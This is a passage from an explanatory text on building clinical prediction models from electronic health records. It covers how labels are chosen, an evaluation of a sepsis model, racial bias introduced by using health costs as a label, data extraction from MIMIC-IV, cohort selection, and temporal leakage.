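Billing codes are the easiest labels to get, since nearly every hospital stay has them. Payment and vague discharge summaries introduce errors into the codes. Albu and colleagues point out that a code can also stand for a condition that doctors considered and then ruled out. In emergency departments, codes may cover only the complaint that brought the patient in. The codes also usually lack a time of onset, so Albu and colleagues consider them generally unsuitable for predicting acute events during a stay.

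A label based on a laboratory threshold comes directly from the test result. A potassium level above a chosen number counts as high potassium, whatever anyone wrote in the chart. The result is also timestamped. But only patients who had the test can get a positive label, and many conditions, such as depression, have no such test.

Published clinical definitions combine several kinds of data, such as a laboratory result, a temperature and a drug. They supply an onset time, and a developer can apply the same rule to ten years of records. But the rules are long, and two programmers working from the same document can produce different labels. The developer also has to handle missing data, for example by deciding whether a fever criterion is met when nobody recorded the temperature. Albu and colleagues suggest comparing the computed labels with codes or with infections that specialists have already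 documented, because disagreements can expose programming errors.

A program can also extract labels from text, such as a radiologist's report on a chest X-ray. A specialist who looked at the image wrote the report, usually soon afterwards, and it may describe findings that no code covers. Fully applying the official definition of central-line infection that Albu and colleagues worked with requires imaging reports. But the wording of reports can make labels hard to extract. "No pneumonia" and "pneumonia cannot be excluded" both contain the word "pneumonia", and the developer has to decide how to label the second. A radiologist also answers the question that the ward asked, so a report that does not mention a finding is weak evidence that it was absent.

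Expert review comes closest to a considered judgement about each patient, but it is slow, and experts disagree, as the two reviewers of Tasmania's emergency codes often did. Requiring a panel to reach consensus reduces individual errors but takes much more work. If the hospital wants to re-evaluate the model after a year of use, the same experts ought to label the new cases in the same way, which Albu and colleagues think is rarely feasible. A common compromise is to train on easily obtained but imperfect "silver" labels and have experts label a smaller sample to check them. *Using binary silver labels in electronic health records-based computable phenotyping algorithms* (2026) applies silver labels to anaphylaxis and acute pancreatitis, and in one of its simulations the checked sample is a random 20% of patients.

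Finally, a developer can use the diagnosis clinicians entered or the treatment they ordered at the time. These decisions are plentiful and timestamped. For Keller, the sources would give the following labels.

| Source | Keller's label | Time attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing code | Sepsis | None during the stay |
| Laboratory threshold | Positive if her lactate is above the cut-off | When staff took the sample |
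| Published definition | Depends on the definition and on signs of organ dysfunction | When she met the criteria |
| Text of the doctor's note | "Possible sepsis" | 01:30 |
| Expert review | Probably sepsis, given the bacteria in the culture | Whatever time the reviewers agree on |
| Clinician's decision | Antibiotic prescribed | 23:10 |

### Diagnosis codes against laboratory results

Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared two of these sources. For seven conditions that a blood test can define, they checked whether admissions with an abnormal result also had a matching diagnosis code. The data covered 59,298 admissions to the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, and 24,639 admissions of children and 159,985 of adults at Stanford in California, all between June 2018 and August 2022.

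The table shows the percentage of admissions with an abnormal result, followed by the percentage with a code.

| | SickKids | Stanford children | Stanford adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury (high creatinine) | 7.7 / 0.3 | 9.2 / 4.6 | 26.1 / 5.9 |
| Anaemia | 25.0 / 1.6 | 42.6 / 17.2 | 74.9 / 19.3 |
| High potassium | 9.2 / 0.1 | 6.5 / 1.4 | 6.1 / 1.5 |
| Low sodium | 6.6 / 0.7 | 16.8 / 2.9 | 33.4 / 3.3 |
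| Low blood sugar | 5.1 / 0.4 | 6.5 / 1.7 | 7.6 / 0.9 |
| Low neutrophils (a white blood cell) | 7.2 / 1.3 | 7.3 / 3.2 | 3.2 / 1.0 |
| Low platelets | 18.0 / 0.3 | 15.6 / 8.7 | 27.9 / 6.5 |

With the laboratory result as the standard, the codes had an average sensitivity of 20.3% and an average specificity of 98.4%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement.

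Some of this gap is reasonable. Three-quarters of the Stanford adults had a haemoglobin below the normal range at some point, and a doctor who sees a slightly low value after an operation may be right not to record anaemia as a diagnosis. The gap is harder to explain in severe cases. SickKids had 810 admissions with severely high potassium and only 38 with a code for high potassium. Even if all 38 codes belonged to severe cases, fewer than 5% of the severe cases would have been coded. For severe kidney injury, the same calculation gives at most 29% (176 codes for 616 admissions).

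The two children's hospitals also differed far more in their codes than in their test results. The odds that an admission had a code were higher at Stanford for all seven conditions, from about twice as high for low neutrophils to 18 times as high for high potassium. A model trained on kidney-injury codes from SickKids would have learned from thousands of children with high creatinine who were labeled "no kidney injury". The pattern of labels would have been very different at Stanford. Codes used as inputs would differ between the hospitals in the same way.

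Labels based on laboratory results can also depend on a hospital's normal range and how often it tests. Low platelets were more common at SickKids than among the Stanford children under each hospital's own normal range (18.0% against 15.6%), but less common under a single fixed threshold (11.9% against 15.6%). SickKids also ran fewer of these tests per day in hospital, so it had fewer chances to find an abnormal value. To make labels comparable across hospitals, a developer should use the measured value rather than the hospital's "low" or "high" flag, and compare how often each hospital tests.

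### One sepsis model and three definitions

Sepsis has no single blood test, and its published definitions serve different purposes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) examined how much a model's measured performance depends on which definition is used. They ran a silent trial, in which a model runs on live records but clinicians do not see its output. The model was the second version of a widely used sepsis model from the EHR company Epic. The first version had done poorly in independent evaluations. Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, had trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters from 2023. The model then scored every adult in the hospitals every 15 minutes from March to August 2024, covering 198,494 emergency visits and hospital stays.

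Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3, the 2016 consensus definition, requires organ dysfunction together with suspected infection. Researchers use this definition most, and it was also the model's training label. American hospitals must use SEP-1 to report the quality of their sepsis care. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), a public-health definition for counting cases, requires sustained antibiotic treatment alongside organ dysfunction.

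| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the time of onset | Culture or antibiotics | Two or more signs of inflammation, with organ dysfunction | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Average precision | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
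| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

Precision is another name for PPV. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average PPV as the alert threshold falls from the highest score and the model catches more of the true cases. A model that scored patients at random would have an average precision equal to the incidence, the share of encounters with sepsis.

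By AUROC the model does best on SEP-1, and by average precision it does best on Sepsis-3. The reason is that PPV, unlike the AUROC, depends on incidence:

PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) ÷ (sensitivity × incidence + false-positive rate × (1 − incidence))

The false-positive rate is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger an alert. For Sepsis-3, at a score threshold of 9, sensitivity was 82.4% and the false-positive rate was 19.3%. With an incidence of 2.9%, the formula gives the reported PPV of 11.4%. If the model had separated SEP-1 cases from other patients equally well, their lower incidence of 1.2% would have cut the PPV to 4.9%. The actual PPV was 6.8% because the model ranks SEP-1 cases better, but this only partly offsets having fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3. For ASE, the same calculation gives 7.8%, but the actual PPV was 5.9% because the model ranks ASE cases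 worse.

Dividing average precision by incidence shows how far the model improves on random scores. The ratio is about 13 for SEP-1, 8 for Sepsis-3 and 6 for ASE, which ranks the definitions in the same order as the AUROC. It is useful for comparing how well the model recognises each definition, but the nurse who answers the alerts needs the PPV itself, which determines the number of false alarms per true case.

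The model's higher precision under Sepsis-3 does not show that it works best for that definition, because a more inclusive definition counts some false alarms as correct even when the model and the patients stay the same. Dutta and colleagues note that, judged against chart review, Sepsis-3's infection criteria catch more true infections than ASE's but also include more patients who have none. Some of the extra precision may therefore come from patients whom a careful reviewer would not call septic.

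The warning time also depends on the definition. Suppose Keller met all three definitions, her lactate result at 00:20 was the first sign of organ dysfunction, and her score from the model crossed the alert threshold at 22:30. Under Sepsis-3, onset is at 23:10, when the doctor ordered the culture, so the alert came 40 minutes before onset. Under SEP-1, onset cannot come before 00:20, so the same alert came at least 110 minutes before onset.

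The mix of patients affects all of these figures. In 68% of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department. Few of those patients had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the sick ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC fell to 0.75 for Sepsis-3, 0.84 for SEP-1 and 0.69 for ASE. Doctors also find these patients' risk the hardest to judge.

An AUROC for "sepsis" means little without the definition and the cohort. Evaluations of the first version of this model reported an AUROC of 0.63 using a definition based on SEP-1 and 0.83 using diagnosis codes. Because the studies took place in different hospitals, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the label.

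### Learning from clinicians' decisions

All three sepsis definitions are meant to describe an illness. A model can instead predict what clinicians will do, an approach called imitation learning. This avoids the cost of expert labels, and it suits fields such as primary care, where doctors often act without reaching a definite diagnosis.

Such a model reproduces clinicians' decisions because training adjusts it until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. For 100 patients who look alike in the record, the best-fitting output is the share who have the label. If 30 of them are depressed and doctors recognised 12, that output is 12%. Suppose that two groups of patients have the same rate of depression, 30%, but doctors recognise 60% of cases in one group and 40% in the other. The model will give the first group a risk of 18% and the second a risk of 12%. Both figures will match the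 recorded diagnoses when the model is tested, and training on ten times as many records would only make them more precise.

*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model of this kind, built using 707,598 primary care visits by 63,176 people aged 65 or over at Penn Medicine. From the patient's past year of records and the symptoms at the visit, the model predicts which of 669 diagnoses and 1,000 orders the clinician will enter. Its developers argue that a group of clinicians often judges better than its individual members, and that the model's advice can be presented as "what your colleagues would do" without claiming that it is correct.

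The model's AUROC was 0.995 when the researchers pooled all diagnoses. Pooling rewards a model for ranking common conditions, such as high blood pressure, above rare diseases. The average across individual diagnoses was 0.896, and it fell to 0.651 when the researchers removed earlier diagnoses from the inputs. Much of the performance therefore seems to come from conditions that had already been diagnosed. Predicting these can help a clinician keep a problem list complete, but it is less useful for finding a disease that everyone has missed. Orders were harder to predict, with a pooled AUROC of 0.812.

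To check the advice itself, the researchers asked ten primary care clinicians to review 799 visits. Each visit came with a list of diagnoses and orders, either from one of two versions of the model or from the actual visit. Without knowing the source, the reviewers marked the items they disagreed with and added any that were missing. The median for diagnoses was one objection per visit for both the models and the real clinicians. On average, the main model's diagnoses received 0.31 more objections than the clinicians' did, within the margin of one that the team had set in advance. Its orders received 1.3 more, outside the margin.

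The reviewers also objected to decisions that real colleagues had made. In the median visit, their objections amounted to 25% of the diagnoses, so another clinician would often dispute a label taken from a single clinician's decision. The team asked staff to name colleagues who were good at diagnosis, identified 25, and trained the second version further on their visits, but reviewers objected to its lists about as often.

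This review is better evidence than an AUROC because it doesn't treat the recorded decision as correct. But its reviewers read charts, which may not mention a depression that nobody asked about. Streiffer and colleagues say that their model may inherit clinicians' tendency to miss delirium, heart failure and depression in older people, and that high accuracy is not evidence of correct diagnosis. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) adds that recorded diagnoses can differ between groups because of access to care or limited resources, even when the illness is equally common.

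### Health costs as a label for health needs

The best-known case of a poorly chosen label comes from a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program, and Healthcare Finance News named its maker as Optum. The program was supposed to find people with complex health needs, but its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (Scientific American), Obermeyer said that cost summarises needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning.

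The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score), so the program was fair when judged by its label. It was not fair when judged by health. At the 97th percentile, the score that led to automatic selection for the extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

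Both results hold because about $1,801 less per year was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Every patient in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and work, and to mistrust and discrimination in care. The program did not use race as an input, but it reproduced the difference in spending because it predicted costs accurately. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

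A count of recorded chronic conditions is imperfect because people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses, which would tend to hide the gap. The researchers also found that Black patients with the same score had higher blood pressure and worse blood sugar control, measurements that depend less on what a doctor chose to write down.

They then trained three new models on the same data with different labels. The table shows the results for the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

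| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels look defensible by the usual measures. The models differ by only a few percentage points in the costs and illnesses they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from one model to another. Doctors who reviewed the program's suggestions corrected little of this. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores.

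Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the label to an index that combined health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training method, cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The extra help should go to the patients who would benefit most from it. Health systems assume that these are the sickest patients, and even a perfect measure of need would not test that assumption.

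The researchers later offered other organisations free help with removing bias, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. Milliman, which sells its own risk scores, tested them in 2020 by comparing chronic conditions in Black and white people with similar scores, but lacked the data to compare how severe the conditions were. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returned to the case to study how the choice of inputs affects who gets selected when the label is biased. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing candidate labels before training a full model. Its developers report that 1,024 patients, 3% of their available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the same three labels. Comparisons like these require a second measure of need in the data, and the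 team that wanted to find overlooked depression in cancer patients had none that was good enough.

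## Extracting the records and selecting the patients

Once a developer has chosen a label, an engineer has to extract the records from the hospital's working databases. Ruth Keller's records are spread over several of them. The registration system holds her name, date of birth and bed, the ward software holds her pulse, and the laboratory keeps its own results. The engineer finds these records, joins them, copies them into a warehouse, translates local terms into standard ones and removes the details that identify her. The researcher who then selects the patients usually has no access to the original databases, so can't easily tell if a patient was lost during extraction.

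MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), the public dataset on which Lübberstedt and colleagues tested their Munich model, is a useful example because its makers publish both their methods and their mistakes. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) builds it from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the work, and the release notes of *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) list later corrections.

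### Joining and copying

Hospital systems file records under numbers for patients, stays or beds, and the intensive care unit may number its patients differently from other wards. A wrong link gives one patient another patient's results. Albu and colleagues suggest checking that two linked records show the same date of birth. Even correctly linked systems can disagree, because a correction made at registration does not always reach the others, so a list of emergency patients over 60 can depend on which system's birth dates the engineer used. If the disagreement persists, Albu and colleagues advise using the version that clinicians will see where the model runs.

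Van Essen and colleagues compared two Dutch databases that drew on the same eight practices in the same year. Together the databases held 49,907 patients, but 5,660 appeared only in the first and 2,390 only in the second. Van Essen and colleagues think part of this mismatch may be due to how the databases identified patients. The second used a code derived from the social security number, while the first used part of the postal code, the year of birth and sex, a combination that neighbours can share. The mix of ages and sexes was almost the same in both databases, so a routine comparison of averages would not have revealed that 16% of the patients were missing from one or the other.

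Linking can also supply the label. The MIMIC team matched the hospital's patients to the Massachusetts death register by name, date of birth and social security number. Of 590,325 people, 150,832 had at least one possible match, and the team accepted 65,805. Of the accepted matches, 78% agreed exactly on last name, birth date and social security number, and another 18% agreed exactly on last name and birth date and had a similar first name. Adding the register raised the number of intensive care patients with a known date of death from 8,223 to 23,844. A developer who used the older release to predict death after discharge could have labelled more than 15,000 dead patients as survivors. Even with the register, patients who moved to another state and died there may still be labelled as survivors.

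Some records copied into the warehouse belong to patients who do not exist. Albu and colleagues mention test patients, whom staff invent to try out new software, and "ghost" admissions left over from a move to a new record system. Staff may also admit a bed or a piece of equipment as a patient so that the laboratory will accept a sample from it. The engineer can use a list of known numbers to remove test patients, but a researcher who sees only an age and a few results may not recognise them.

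The same stay can also appear twice under different numbers, for example when an engineer extracts the data in two batches. If one copy ends up in the training set and the other in the test set, the developer tests the model on a patient it was trained on. Real repeat stays cause a milder form of this problem. MIMIC-IV has 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people, and someone who leaves the unit for a planned operation and comes back counts as two stays. Developers should therefore split the data by person, not by stay.

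Other data go missing because the request was too narrow. If Keller had blood tests at the clinic the day before she was admitted, the hospital may have filed them under an outpatient visit, and an extraction limited to inpatients would leave them out. An extraction limited to intensive care can miss catheter infections, because clinicians often consider patients at risk for 48 hours after the catheter is removed, and by then many are on another ward. In one MIMIC-IV release, 713,117 records of drugs given to patients, about 2.5% of the table, had no link to a hospital stay because their times fell before the official admission or after the official discharge. The next release restored the links.

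### Translating local terms

Hospitals often use different names for the same thing, so engineers often map local names to a common data model. A widely used model from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) has a fixed set of tables and a standard code for each concept. Researchers can then run the same program on data from several hospitals.

The engineer still has to find every local item that belongs under a standard code, and OMOP does not help with that. Albu and colleagues describe a hospital where nurses record catheters on a standard form, except for dialysis catheters, which the kidney department records on its own form. An engineer who maps only the standard form will leave the dialysis patients out of the catheter cohort. Every row will be correct, and nothing will show that anyone is missing. Patients can also be missing for a limited period if a menu label changes,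 for instance from "central catheter" to "central venous catheter", and the engineer maps only one of them.

Mapping can also merge data that a model should keep separate. Engineers sometimes replace detailed diagnosis codes with broad groups, which may hide the one diagnosis that predicts the outcome. Albu and colleagues recommend supplying both versions. Laboratory values are harder to map, because two results can have the same name and unit and still not be comparable. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* (van Maurik, Doodeman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a thyroid hormone whose normal range is 7 to 16 on one manufacturer's analyser and 11 to 21 on another's. A result of 18 is high on the first machine and normal on the second. When a laboratory changes machines, nobody notes it in the patients' records.

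Some differences between databases come from definitions that their managers chose for good reasons. One of the Dutch databases counted 8.58 contacts per patient and the other 7.40, because the first included every billing code and the second passed on only a selection. Diabetes was equally common in both, but cough was 22% more common in the second (63.1 against 51.8 patients per 1,000 patient-years). Van Essen and colleagues suggest that this is because people with diabetes see their doctor about it repeatedly but count only once, so losing a few visits in processing rarely removes them from the total, while a cough may be recorded at only a single visit. The difference in cough fell just below the researchers' threshold for relevance, but it would affect a model that relies on recent minor complaints more than one that relies on chronic disease.

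### Removing identities

American privacy rules list 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates, that a hospital must remove before it can treat a dataset as de-identified. The MIMIC team replaced patient numbers with random ones and deleted from the notes anything that either of two programs flagged as identifying. It also moved each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200 by adding a random number of days.

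The team shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, so two measurements taken four hours apart are still four hours apart. The shift differs between patients, so the real time between their admissions is lost. Two people admitted in "2130" may have been in the hospital ten years apart, so a researcher can't work out how full the ward was or how many patients each nurse had. A switch to a new analyser also no longer shows up as a jump on a particular date. To let researchers study changes in practice, the team gives an approximate three-year period for each patient.

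Albu and colleagues say that date shifting should also preserve the season, the weekday and the time of day. Shifting dates by whole days preserves the time of day, but it preserves the weekday only if the number of days is a multiple of seven. These details matter for a model that uses the timing of tests as an input.

MIMIC-IV also lists everyone over 89 as 91 and omits deaths more than a year after a patient's last discharge. These are reasonable compromises to make the data shareable. But the live system uses true ages and dates, and a model trained on MIMIC-IV cannot have learned how a patient of 90 differs from one of 99.

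### One hospital in Boston

PhysioNet (2026), which hosts MIMIC-IV, still lists version 3.1, from October 2024, as the current release. This version covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. Of the 364,627 people in it, 141,175 were seen only in the emergency department. The first MIMIC, by comparison, contained monitor signals and transcribed paper records from just over 90 patients.

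Researchers use MIMIC so much largely because they can get access to it. Hospitals rarely share records, but anyone who completes a course on research with human subjects and signs an agreement can apply for MIMIC. It is also detailed, and its users share their code. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found that 344 of 572 studies predicting deterioration in intensive care (60%) used it. *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV* (Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,150 articles on MIMIC-IV alone from 2021 to 2024, mostly about deaths, sepsis and kidney injury. MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25* reports that developers have used MIMIC to build models such as PULSE-HF, which predicts the course of heart failure from an electrocardiogram.

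MIMIC is also more realistic than much of what came before it. In *Use of machine learning in geriatric clinical care for chronic diseases*, Choudhury, Renjilian and Asan (2020) reviewed 35 studies and found that very few used hospital data. Most relied on databases built for research, with complete and standardised entries, whereas the MIMIC team deliberately left its data uncleaned.

MIMIC still comes from one hospital, with its own patients, equipment and practices. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* (Kallout, Lamer and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,307 clinical studies based on open intensive care databases, most of them on versions of MIMIC. The corresponding author worked in China in 689 of the studies and in the United States in 370, so many of the people who build these models work in health systems that the data do not describe.

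Testing a model at another hospital shows how well it generalizes, but only 84 of the 572 studies that Rockenschaub and colleagues reviewed included such a test. On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The average fall may be slightly exaggerated, because the review used whichever algorithm had done best on the original data, and chance usually inflates the best score a little. On the other hand, 36 of the 84 studies used no data other than MIMIC and eICU, a collection from 208 American hospitals, so they can't show how a model would perform outside the United States.

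The AUROC also misses a common failure, in which the model ranks patients well but overestimates everyone's risk. Van Maurik and colleagues describe a model from specialist centres that other researchers tested in ordinary hospitals. The patients there were older and had more risk factors, yet the outcome was less common, and the model severely overestimated their risk.

### Requiring enough data

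After extraction, researchers apply their own rules about which patients to keep. Many require plenty of data for each patient, such as at least two results of a certain blood test. Rusanov and colleagues studied how such rules affect a cohort and found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy ones.

The researchers needed a measure of health that did not depend on the amount of data in the record. The anaesthetist's classification of the patient's health comes close, because it also draws on an examination and on what relatives and other doctors say. The researchers counted the days with data in the year before the anaesthetic and adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, type of operation and other factors. Compared with healthy patients, those with mild disease had 1.47 times as many days with laboratory results, and those with severe disease that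 was not an immediate threat to life had 3.38 times as many. The difference was larger for medication orders, with the most severely ill having 6.85 times as many days with orders as healthy patients.

Of the 10,000 patients in the whole sample, a quarter had no laboratory results from that year and 54% had no medication orders. A rule requiring even one medication order would have removed more than half of the sample, disproportionately the healthier patients.

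Healthy patients can also have full records. The sample included 1,802 women giving birth after uncomplicated pregnancies and living organ donors. Nearly all were in good health, but they had laboratory results on an average of 6.5 days, compared with 3.4 for everyone else, because pregnancy and donation involve routine tests. A developer who requires a certain number of tests could end up with a cohort of very sick people and healthy mothers.

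The exact ratios apply to patients who had an anaesthetic, mostly at a large referral centre in New York. Some of the healthy patients may have had their tests elsewhere, so the gap could be smaller in a health system that provides all its patients' care. Dropping records with gaps or sparse values can shift a cohort in the same direction.

*In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2025) shows why researchers accept this drawback. The study used MIMIC-IV and kept only patients who spent at least 48 hours in intensive care. This gave the model more measurements per patient and removed people admitted only for routine monitoring after clot-dissolving treatment. The researchers acknowledge that the rule may make the cohort less representative. It excludes patients who died in the first two days as well as those who recovered quickly.

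### Rules that use the future

The 48-hour rule is workable if the model gives its first answer at 48 hours, because by then the hospital knows who is still in intensive care. If the model gives an answer on arrival, nobody knows yet who will stay for two days, so the live system would have to score every patient, including the kinds the developer removed.

Choosing patients by diagnosis raises the same difficulty. Suppose a developer wants to predict deaths among heart patients and selects them by the codes on their discharge bills. Everyone in this cohort turned out to have heart disease. At the bedside, the model will be used on people with chest pain, some of whom have heart disease and others a pulled muscle or a blood clot in the lung. Albu and colleagues class this as leakage, although the code is not among the model's inputs. The developer has used it to choose which patients are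 in the data. Selecting everyone who was ever on the cardiology ward has the same flaw, since a patient may have spent the first three days in the emergency department and intensive care.

*Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients* (2025) tested a model on 1,143 MIMIC-IV stays with a confirmed heart attack, out of 76,938 stays. Whether a hospital could use such a model depends on when that confirmation is available. A blood test and an electrocardiogram can confirm a heart attack within hours, but the billing diagnoses in MIMIC-IV come from coders who read the doctors' signed notes.

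Albu and colleagues suggest that developers could select patients by the reason for admission or by codes from earlier stays, since both are on file when the patient arrives. Alternatively, the model could start predicting only when the patient reaches the cardiology ward. If the model is to make predictions while patients are alive, developers should never exclude patients because they later died.

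### What selection does to an alert

Selection also changes how common the condition is in the data. Developers sometimes build a balanced set, with one unaffected patient for every affected one, to train the model on plenty of cases. The table compares how a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 performs on such a set and in a hospital where 3% of patients have the condition.

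| | Balanced research set | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 1,000 | 60 |
| Patients without it | 1,000 | 1,940 |
| Correct alerts | 800 | 48 |
| False alerts | 100 | 194 |
| PPV | 89% | 20% |

The model distinguishes patients with the condition from those without it equally well in both columns. An alert is eight times as likely in a patient who has the condition (0.80 ÷ 0.10), so it multiplies the odds of having the condition by eight. The odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1 in the balanced set, a probability of 89%, and from 3:97 to 24:97 in the hospital, a probability of 20%.

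The model's risk estimates need the same correction. A risk of 90% in the balanced set means odds of 9:1. Multiplying these by 3/97 gives odds of about 0.28, or a risk of 22%. A developer who balanced the set on purpose knows this factor and can apply it. If the condition became more common as a side effect of several exclusion rules, the developer may not realise that the estimates need correcting.

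Even a PPV of 20% is optimistic if the specificity of 0.90 came from easy comparisons. In many of the studies that Choudhury and colleagues reviewed, the model had to separate patients from healthy volunteers. In a hospital, most people without the condition have some other illness, which may look similar. If the specificity falls to 0.80, the model raises 388 false alerts instead of 194, and the PPV is 11%.

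### Following the patients who drop out

A patient flow chart helps check all of these rules. The developer starts with every stay in the extraction, counts how many each rule removes and describes the patients removed. The developer then checks whether the live system will also exclude these patients from scoring. The table does this for an invented sepsis model that starts scoring patients at Keller's hospital when they reach the ward after surgery.

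| Rule | Stays removed | Later sepsis among them | Can the live system apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test patients and duplicate stays | 240 | Not applicable | Yes, with a list of test patients |
| Younger than 18 | 360 | 4 | Yes, from the date of birth |
| Sepsis before surgery | 600 | Not applicable | Only if somebody has recorded it |
| Fewer than two blood tests during the stay | 3,000 | 15 | No |
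| Died or went home within a day | 800 | 24 | No |

The rules leave 7,000 of the hospital's 12,000 surgical stays, and 350 of these patients (5%) developed sepsis on the ward. The live system cannot apply the last two rules, so it will also score the 3,800 patients they exclude. Of the resulting 10,800 patients, 389 (3.6%) developed sepsis. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the PPV falls from 30% in the developer's cohort to 23% on the ward. The true figure is uncertain because nobody has tested the model on the patients with few blood tests. Some of them may also have had sepsis that went unrecorded because no one looked for it.

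The developer can put these patients back into the cohort or have the live system wait for a second blood test before it gives a score. If it waits, the hospital needs to know how many patients will have no score when they fall ill. Published results can also leave out such patients. For example, a 2026 validation of Epic's sepsis model excluded sepsis cases that had no early blood count.

A flow chart begins with the patients the engineer found, so it can't show those missed during extraction. To check for missing patients, van Maurik and colleagues recommend asking a clinician to list patients who should be in the dataset and then looking them up. If the engineer had overlooked the special form for dialysis catheters, a short list from a kidney nurse would be enough to expose the mistake.

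## Fixing what was known at the moment of prediction

After choosing the cohort, the developer has to decide how much of each patient's record the model may use. A model trained on finished charts such as Ruth Keller's learns from entries that nobody could have seen at the moment of prediction. Researchers call this temporal leakage.

### Several times for one entry

An entry's event time is when something happened to the patient, such as a nurse taking her pulse. A blood test has a collection time, when somebody draws the sample, and a result time, when the laboratory releases the value. The entry time is when staff type an observation or start a note. The storage time is when the system saves the entry where colleagues can read it and a model can use it.

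Suppose the hospital runs a model at 06:00 on the morning after Keller's fever to estimate her risk of needing intensive care within a day. A nurse drew blood at 05:40, and the laboratory will release the result at 06:50. A surgeon examined Keller at 05:50 but will not file the note until 14:10.

| Entry | Time it describes | Time it becomes visible | Visible at 06:00? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse of 112 | 21:40 | 22:15 | Yes |
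| Evening lactate | Shortly after 23:10 | 00:20 | Yes |
| Note on possible sepsis | 23:10 | 01:30 | Yes |
| Morning blood test | 05:40 | 06:50 | No, only that a result is pending |
| Surgeon's note | 05:50 | 14:10 | No |
| Blood culture result | Shortly after 23:10 | Two days later | No |
| Sepsis code | The whole stay | After discharge | No |

A developer who keeps every entry that describes a time before 06:00 will include the morning result, the surgeon's note and the culture result. The culture result would do the most damage, because it shows whether bacteria were growing in Keller's blood, which her doctors did not learn until two days later.

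MIMIC-IV has two time columns for laboratory results. According to the documentation for its *labevents* table, "charttime" is usually when staff took the specimen, and "storetime" is when the result became available to care providers. Charttime is usually much earlier than storetime.

Albu and colleagues recommend using the result time for a model's inputs but the collection time for labels, to establish when an outcome began. If the label is kidney injury and the 05:40 sample is the first with high creatinine, the injury had begun by 05:40, although staff learn of it at 06:50. A model running at 06:00 still must not use that value. The developer also has to decide in advance whether an alert at 06:00 would count as a useful warning, since the patient already has the condition but nobody knows yet.

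### How far the record runs behind

Delays of this kind are common. In *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System*, a study of emergency-team calls on a general ward, vital signs reached the record an average of 44.7 minutes after measurement without wireless devices and 4.3 minutes with them. On a ward with the longer delay, a pulse taken at 05:30 would typically still be missing from the record at 06:00.

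Emergencies can make the delay longer, because staff cannot type while resuscitating someone. *Evaluation of comprehensiveness and reliability of electronic health records concerning resuscitation efforts* examined 138 cases in academic intensive care units and found a median delay of 125.5 minutes before staff documented the resuscitation. In a tenth of the cases, the delay was more than six hours.

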